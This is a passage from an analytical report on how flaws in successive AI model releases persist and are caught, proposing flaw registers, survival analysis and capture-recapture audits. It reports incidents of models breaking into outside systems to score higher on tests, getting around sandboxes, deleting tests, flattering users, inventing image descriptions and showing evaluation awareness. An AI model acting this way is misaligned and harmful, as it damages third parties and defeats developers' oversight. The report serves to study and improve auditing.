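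METR describes its review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though METR says that nothing was removed and that the conclusions didn't change. METR's separate investigation of the cybersecurity incidents is to have much wider access, including to transcripts and staff.

METR (2026) had raised a similar doubt in March, when it questioned whether Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.6 was sensitive enough, because of evaluation awareness. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. Nobody yet knew that an early version of the model had broken into real systems in January. That happened in a test rather than in public use, so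 it doesn't refute METR's judgement, but a lack of known incidents is weaker evidence of low risk when such an incident can go unnoticed for months.

If the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, it can be assumed to stay low only while those limits last, and someone has to notice when they end. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

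Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the problem goes beyond one company. She thinks it is too early to talk of outside auditors "verifying" safety claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful models might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made the models safer or taught them to do well on the tests.

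### Correction lag and the pace of release

Even a detectable flaw can persist through many releases if developers take longer to correct it than to build the next model. Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.1 are dated 28 May and 1 September 2026. Anthropic made five releases in those 96 days, including these two and counting each Fable and Mythos pair as one model, so releases were 24 days apart on average.

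Four months isn't an unusually long time to correct a flaw. OpenAI took about that long after GPT-5.1 to retire the personality that had spread the goblin habit, and GPT-5.5 still had the habit. At one release every 24 days, a flaw that lasts 120 days is present in five releases, whereas at one every 60 days it would be present in only two.

In the simple balance, if flaws last five releases instead of two, *r* falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If each release still adds eight new detectable flaws, the stock settles at 40 instead of 16. But a release that comes 24 days after the last one may contain less new training than one that comes after 60, and so add fewer flaws. If it adds 40% as many, the stock stays at 16. The stock depends on how many flaws arrive per month and how many months each one lasts, so frequent releases are harmful only if they increase one of these.

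Counting releases also misrepresents how quickly flaws are corrected when a developer trains several models at once. Suppose someone finds a flaw today and corrects the training data tomorrow, but three other models have nearly finished training on the old data. All three may be released with the flaw over the next two months. Correction would then look slow, although the developer fixed the cause in a day. Conversely, if the next release comes from a separate training run that never used the faulty data, the flaw will seem to have been corrected even though that model never had it.

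Anthropic's five releases were two Opus models, two Fable and Mythos pairs and one Sonnet model. Successive releases within the Opus line, or within the Fable and Mythos line, were roughly two or three months apart, not 24 days. Measuring correction lag properly would require knowing when each model's training began and which data and tasks it shared with the others.

Some faults last much longer because nobody checks for them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's safeguards, from May 2025 to April 2026. The fault wasn't in a model, but it would have affected every model the contractors used in that time.

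### Smaller changes and faster audits

Frequent releases can also make faults easier to correct, because each update can contain fewer changes. If an update combines ten changes, a new fault could come from any one of them or any combination, which gives 1,023 possible causes. With two changes, there are only three. Smaller updates would have narrowed OpenAI's search for the cause of GPT-4o's flattery.

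This advantage is greatest when each release is a modest revision of the last. A newly pretrained model changes almost everything at once, even if it comes soon after the previous one. The developer also has to test each small change before adding the next, or the changes accumulate as they would in one large update.

AI models speed up the testing. After finding the fourth cybersecurity incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Human reviewers spending five minutes on each would have needed more than 380 working years. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is good evidence that such searches can cover far more than people could, but the monitor that accepted Mythos 5's reasoning shows that coverage doesn't guarantee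 good judgement. July's smaller search failed because it didn't include the transcripts that mattered.

When Anthropic gave weaker models more computing time and better instructions and tools, the models found more of the loopholes in training tasks that stronger models later exploited. This is encouraging because a developer has to check tasks before the stronger model exists.

AI systems can search a model's internal signals as well as its answers. Anthropic had a Claude-based investigator look for conflicts between Opus 4.8's internal signals and its stated reasoning. In one case, a user had asked the model to describe an image that wasn't there. The model invented a description and never mentioned the problem in its reasoning, but an internal signal for a missing attachment was active. The text alone would not have shown that the model had registered the image's absence.

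### Deliberate slowing

Developers can also give detection more time by slowing down. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause model training. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models, including Astra, for two weeks while it secured its training environments and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It estimated that the new monitoring would require about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors.

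The models' break-in at another company also led OpenAI to discover an older fault. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had been training models for months without noticing that they could use what amounted to a shared message board.

Anthropic also slowed some of its reinforcement learning that summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these temporary changes were a good first step. But he wanted all the leading companies to slow down predictably, in a way outsiders could verify, and said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

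On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continues, but Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, compared with the 24 hours it spent checking an early Mythos Preview before wide internal use.

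Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Such a small effect is plausible, since research continues at Anthropic and other companies keep training models. But the estimate doesn't measure how many flaws Anthropic might find or correct during the delay, which depends on how it uses the time. Six weeks is also short compared with the seven months that the January break-in went unnoticed.

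## What release records would settle the question

Anthropic kept the transcripts from the January break-in, so it could date both the incident and its discovery seven months later. Few flaws have such a complete history. A developer usually reports only whether a new model shows a fault more or less often than the last one, which doesn't show when the fault began, whether an earlier correction had failed, or how many similar faults remain undiscovered. The three views disagree about these things, so a study that recorded them over several years of releases could decide between them.

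### A register of flaws

The study would need a register with one entry for each flaw. The table shows possible entries for three known cases.

| | Flattery in GPT-4o | Goblins in OpenAI's models | Password guessing in Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release with it | Update of April 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Unknown |
| Discovered | Within two days | November 2025 | 2026, while training Mythos 5.1 |
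| Corrected | About four days after release | Not by GPT-5.5 | Not by Mythos 5.1 |
| Returned | Probably itself the return of an older tendency | Rose again in GPT-5.5 after a partial fall | Unknown |
| Severity | Potentially serious | Harmless | Potentially serious |
| Cause | Probably a reward based on users' ratings | Mainly a reward for a playful style | Probably faulty training tasks |

These are among the best-documented flaws of any AI model, and their entries still have gaps.

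The researchers would need to set rules for filling in the register before they saw any results. One rule would define when two faults count as one. The goblins, raccoons and pigeons had a common cause, so they belong in one entry, but a researcher who didn't know the cause might have made three. The people who score severity also shouldn't know which release a fault came from, because their opinion about the trend could influence the scores.

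### Dating a flaw by testing old models

A flaw's discovery date is weak evidence of when the flaw began. To find out when it began, a developer has to keep its old releases and run the test that reveals the flaw on each one. Ozment and Schechter could date OpenBSD's vulnerabilities in a similar way because the old versions of the code still existed.

*Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) gives a small example with Claude models, which sometimes deleted the tests that came with a piece of code. In Python, Haiku 3 kept all the tests, Haiku 3.5 kept none, and Haiku 4.5 kept all of them, so the fault began with Haiku 3.5 and was gone by Haiku 4.5. In Rust, Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 dropped every test, while Opus 4.6 kept all 28. The Rust fault lasted at least three releases, but the register could only give its start as "Opus 4 or earlier" because Opus 4 was the earliest version in the comparison.

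*The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (2025) measures the life of a vulnerability in Java software from the first release that contains it to the next release that doesn't. This method ignores vulnerabilities that come back later, which would be a serious omission for AI models because retraining can revive an old tendency. A developer should therefore test every stored release, even after finding one without the flaw, and record each return.

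It takes many runs to determine when a rare flaw first appeared. If a flaw appears once in 10,000 tasks, each stored release needs about 30,000 runs without it before there is convincing evidence that the release doesn't have the flaw.

An old model may also pass a test because it isn't capable of the behavior the test looks for, which may be why OpenAI's earlier models gave up when a sandbox blocked them. Researchers could check by giving those models a sandbox with an obvious hole. If the models used it, they already had the tendency to get around a sandbox, and newer models are only more skilled at it.

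Release records would need to include the system prompt, the safeguards and the software that runs the model as well as the weights, because all of these affect behaviour. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, lists as a limitation that outsiders can test older models only as the provider serves them now. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced change in infrastructure was the cause, though a single failure could also be chance.

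Dating flaws also shows, after a delay, how good earlier audits were. Suppose an audit found 50 flaws in a release, and two years later the register lists 80 flaws that the release had. The audit found at most 62.5% of them, since more may still turn up. Repeating this for each release would show whether *d*, the detectable share in the simple balance, is rising or falling. Older releases have had more time for hidden flaws to emerge, so researchers should compare all releases at the same age, such as two years after launch.

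### Fixed and fresh tests

Every release should go through a frozen set of tests and a new set. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends that the frozen set include previously observed failures and be rerun whenever the model version changes. The new set is meant to catch new kinds of flaw, which old tests mostly miss.

A fixed set of test questions also becomes less reliable with age. Parikh warns that public questions can end up in training data, so a long-running record needs fresh ones too. Researchers should run each fresh set on both new releases and stored old ones, as Anthropic does with some older models when it updates its audit.

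Suppose misbehaviour on a fixed set of questions falls from 6% in one release to 1% in the next. Researchers then write a new set and test both releases on it. If the rates on the new set are 6% and 5%, most of the improvement applies only to the familiar questions. If they are 6% and 1%, the improvement is probably general.

Simple tests are affordable. Parikh's chat tests cost a median of three cents per model, and the tests of coding agents cost about two dollars per configuration. Tests for rare or severe behaviour in long tasks would cost far more.

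### Telling change from noise

Two runs of the same model rarely give identical results, so some apparent flaws are only chance. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) measured this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, an early comparison of OpenAI's models from March and June 2023. GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed on 27% of questions between the two versions. Two runs of the March version differed on 2.8% of questions, and two runs of the June version differed on 7.0%, so chance explains only a small part of the change between versions.

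A register needs to record individual answers as well as totals, because a total can barely change even when many answers do. In Sheng and Lu's 2023 comparison, GPT-3.5's accuracy on a medical exam fell by only 0.8 percentage points, but 27.9% of its answers changed.

Researchers also have to identify the right fault. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% in March to 10% in June because the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed all text that wasn't code, the share that passed the tests rose from 52% to 70% over the same period. The register should therefore list a failure to follow formatting instructions rather than a loss of programming ability.

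*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) offers a more systematic way to separate change from noise. "Disposition" here means a model's stable tendencies, such as whether it accepts being shut down. Kaplan first compared samples from the same unchanged model. On questions about self-interest, two samples typically differed by about three percentage points. The difference was statistically significant for 2 of 40 model versions, the number expected by chance at the usual 5% level.

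With 30 questions, each in six wordings, the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time was about 3 points for a model that nearly always gave the aligned answer, and 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. Detecting changes half this size would take four times as many questions. A better judge model would not help much, because most of the noise came from the tested models.

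Detecting changes in rare behaviour takes much larger samples. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. Replies to different wordings of the same question are not independent, which multiplied the variance in Kaplan's data by up to three, so the comparison could need up to 12,000 replies from each model. Reports of "no change" should therefore include how large a change the comparison could have missed.

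Even a precise test can miss a change if it uses only one setting. Kaplan fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it gave aligned answers on self-interest only 1.2 points less often than a version trained on good advice. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30 points. The effect may be weaker in a frontier model, since this model was small and its training was deliberately bad. But testing with reasoning on and off takes little extra work, and a register should record the setting for each result.

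Once researchers know the noise level, they can set the threshold for a behavioural shift, as Ciaperoni and colleagues define it. The threshold should be at least as large as the smallest change the test can reliably detect, or the register will fill with chance results.

This definition compares only neighbouring releases, so it can miss slow changes. If a fault becomes 4 points more common with each of five releases, no single increase reaches a 10-point threshold, although the total rise is 20 points. Also comparing each release with a fixed older one would catch this.

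A complete check could then run as follows:

1. Test the same release twice to measure the noise.
2. Compare the new release with the previous one and with a fixed older one.
3. Repeat any apparent shift with new questions. With 30 behaviours and a 5% significance level, even an unchanged model would produce one or two false alarms on average.
4. Test versions saved during training to find the stage at which the shift began.
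5. Retrain without the suspected cause, where that is affordable, and see whether the behaviour disappears.

### How long flaws last

Some flaws will still be uncorrected when the study ends. Leaving them out would make correction look faster than it is, because the most persistent flaws are the most likely to be left out.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment, solves this problem. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) applies it to vulnerabilities in Linux. An unfixed vulnerability counts for as long as the researchers followed it, and then drops out of the calculation without counting as fixed. The estimated share of flaws that survive to time *t* is

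*S*(*t*) = (1 − *c*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *c*₂/*n*₂) × … × (1 − *c*ₜ/*n*ₜ)

where *n* is the number of flaws still under observation at each step and *c* is the number corrected at that step. The table works through an invented example with ten flaws.

| Releases since the flaw began | Still under observation | Corrected | Estimated share uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 70% |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 50% |
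| 3 | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 33% |

The records for one flaw end after the second release and those for another end after the third, because both flaws are too recent to have been followed longer. Two more remain uncorrected after the fourth. The full calculation suggests that a third of all flaws last more than four releases. The six corrected flaws lasted only 1.8 releases on average, so looking at them alone would make flaws seem to disappear quickly.

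Researchers should plot separate curves for how long flaws last before discovery and how long they last afterward. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) does something similar for software vulnerabilities, measuring the time from introduction to disclosure separately from whether anyone fixed them. If a flaw stays hidden for ten months and disappears within a month of discovery, the developer needs better detection. If it is discovered within a month but lasts another ten, the developer needs better corrections. Researchers can use the same method to measure how long flaws stay corrected.

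Survival analysis can't include flaws that nobody has found. People have more chances to notice a flaw that lasts through many releases, so the flaws in the register last longer than average. But the best-hidden flaws may last longest and never enter the register. Testing old releases with new audits reduces both problems because it can reveal flaws that came and went unnoticed.

### Estimating how many flaws remain unfound

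Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many flaws two auditing teams have missed. If the teams find *n*₁ and *n*₂ flaws, with *m* in common, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose one team finds 40 flaws and the other 30, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all flaws, there are 100 in total. Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58, which leaves an estimated 42 that neither team found.

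When the numbers are this small, chance can change the estimate a lot. If there are really 100 flaws, the overlap could easily be anywhere from 8 to 16, which would give estimates from 150 down to 75.

Shared blind spots are more serious, because they make the estimate too low. Suppose the release has another 60 flaws that neither team's methods can detect. The teams still find 40 and 30 flaws, with 12 in common, so they still estimate a total of 100. The true total is 160, of which 102 are still unfound, and the teams could not detect the error from their results.

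The estimate can also be too low when every flaw is detectable but some are much easier to find than others. Suppose a release has 50 easy flaws and 100 hard ones, and each team independently finds 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each team finds 40, about 19 of them in common, so the estimate is 84 when the true total is 150. But if the teams divide up the work, with one testing chat and the other coding, they will find few of the same flaws even if both are thorough, and the estimate will be too high.

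Software researchers have met these problems in practice. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues compared capture-recapture estimates with the known number of defects in requirements documents that NASA staff had inspected. The estimates tended to be too low, sometimes by a lot, and no method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also report underestimates and propose correcting them with a factor based on experience.

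For AI models, the independence of the teams matters even more than their number. Four auditors built on the same model could all miss the same flaws, as Bowkis and colleagues fear. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) shows how much a different kind of evidence can help. The study used incomplete logs to estimate how many actions AI agents had taken, then compared the estimates with the true number. With two activity logs and a record of what the agents had changed by the end, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. Without the record of changes, it did so in only 10.

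That result concerns actions in logs, so it doesn't show how well the method would work for flaws. It is still a reason to combine AI audits with human testers and reports from real use, which are less likely to share the same gaps. Theodoro also found that the method can fail without warning. In one simulation, records of the actions that left no trace in the final state were a fifth more likely to go missing. The interval then contained the true number only 18.7% of the time, but it was barely wider than before.

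Matching records was another source of error. In one of Theodoro's simulated settings, the interval contained the true number 94.6% of the time when exact identifiers linked the records, but 40.1% of the time when the records had to be matched by what the action did. Flaws have no natural identifiers, so two teams may describe the same flaw differently. If the researchers then recognise only 8 of the 12 matches, the estimate rises from 100 to 150.

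Researchers could also plant flaws in a model and measure what share the auditors find. Briand and colleagues cite the objection that planted software defects are much easier to find than natural ones. Testing the auditors' results against real flaws that people discovered later and traced to the audited release avoids this problem, but those flaws take years to collect. A good study would use all these methods and treat the capture-recapture estimate as a probable minimum unless the teams had divided up the work.

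### What each view predicts

The table shows what each view implies if researchers search every release equally hard. The severity-weighted total is the expected harm from all flaws, found and unfound.

| Measure | Flaws accumulate | Correction outpaces new flaws | Flaws become rarer but more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| New flaws per release | Level or rising | Level or falling | Level or falling, and each appears less often |
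| Lifetime | Long, especially for hidden flaws | Short and getting shorter | Short for common flaws, longer for rare, severe ones |
| Share returning after correction | High | Low | Low for common flaws |
| Unfound share | Rising | Falling | May be small, but includes some severe flaws |
| Severity-weighted total | Rising even with constant use | Falling with constant use | Rising as abilities, access and use grow |
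| Result that would count against the view | Hidden flaws mostly vanish within a few releases, and the total number is level or falling | Later audits keep finding many old flaws in releases that had passed their tests | The severity-weighted total stays level or falls while abilities and use grow |

The number of new flaws per release is the least useful of these measures for telling the views apart, because a steady number is consistent with all three views. Flaw lifetimes and the share of flaws not yet found are better for deciding between accumulation and correction, because they show whether hidden flaws go away and whether developers are getting better at finding them.

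Researchers should calculate the severity-weighted total twice, once with each release's actual use and once assuming equal use for every release. If only the first total rises, similar flaws are having more chances to do harm because people are using the systems more. If the second also rises, the flaws themselves have become more numerous, more frequent or more severe, and researchers could use the register to tell which. Because one severe flaw can dominate the total, they should also report the total without its largest entry.

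To search every release equally hard, auditors would need to run the latest audit on all the stored releases at once. Even then, the auditing model's training data may include descriptions of the old models' flaws, which would make those models look worse than newer ones. New scenarios written by people who haven't seen the register would reduce this bias.

Slow changes would take years to detect. If the true average rose from 10 new flaws per release to 12, chance variation would leave the result borderline even with 20 releases before the change and 20 after it. At Anthropic's 2026 rate, 40 releases would take about three years. Several developers using the same definitions could get an answer sooner, provided their models didn't differ too much. Large changes in how long flaws last, or in the share that goes unfound, might show up earlier.

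### Which records exist

System cards give release dates, comparisons with a few earlier models and sometimes the cause of a flaw, but they seldom track one flaw across many releases with the same test. Incident databases list harmful events, not flaws, so one flaw may appear many times and another never. People who report an event often can't tell which version of a model was running.

Version notes give the dates of announced changes, but providers also change models without notice. Kaplan cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A register organised by model name would have listed the two versions as one release.

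For most commercial models, only the developer holds the old weights, the versions saved during training, the training data and rewards, and the internal monitoring records. Outsiders can test a closed model only while the developer offers it. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, so independent researchers could start a register for families such as Qwen or Llama now. Without the training data, though, they could rarely establish causes.

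New laws require some disclosure. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the report must give the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't require developers to list known flaws or changes since the previous model.

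California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovery, but the definition is narrow and mostly concerns death, injury or catastrophic damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control outside a test, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. GPT-4o's flattery and the goblins would not qualify, and the break-ins by Claude models probably wouldn't either. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the state will publish yearly totals without names, so readers won't be able to match an incident to a release.

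New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) states that developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and that these reports will be exempt from public records law.

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice comes closest to the register. Under the chapter reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers that sign the code report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, giving the start and end dates, the model involved, the harm, their response and an analysis of the root cause. They also send the office a report on each model and, when they update that report, a dated list of changes. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*,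 in November 2025 the Commission issued a standard form for the incident reports.

This would supply several of the register's fields, but only for flaws that have already contributed to serious harm. The public gets at most a summary of the model reports, and developers don't have to publish even that if a new model is at least about as safe as an earlier one. Developers must keep documentation of a model's design, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after it reaches the market, but the required documentation doesn't include the model's weights. In 2034 a regulator could read how a developer had tested a model from 2026 but might be unable to check the model for a newly discovered flaw.
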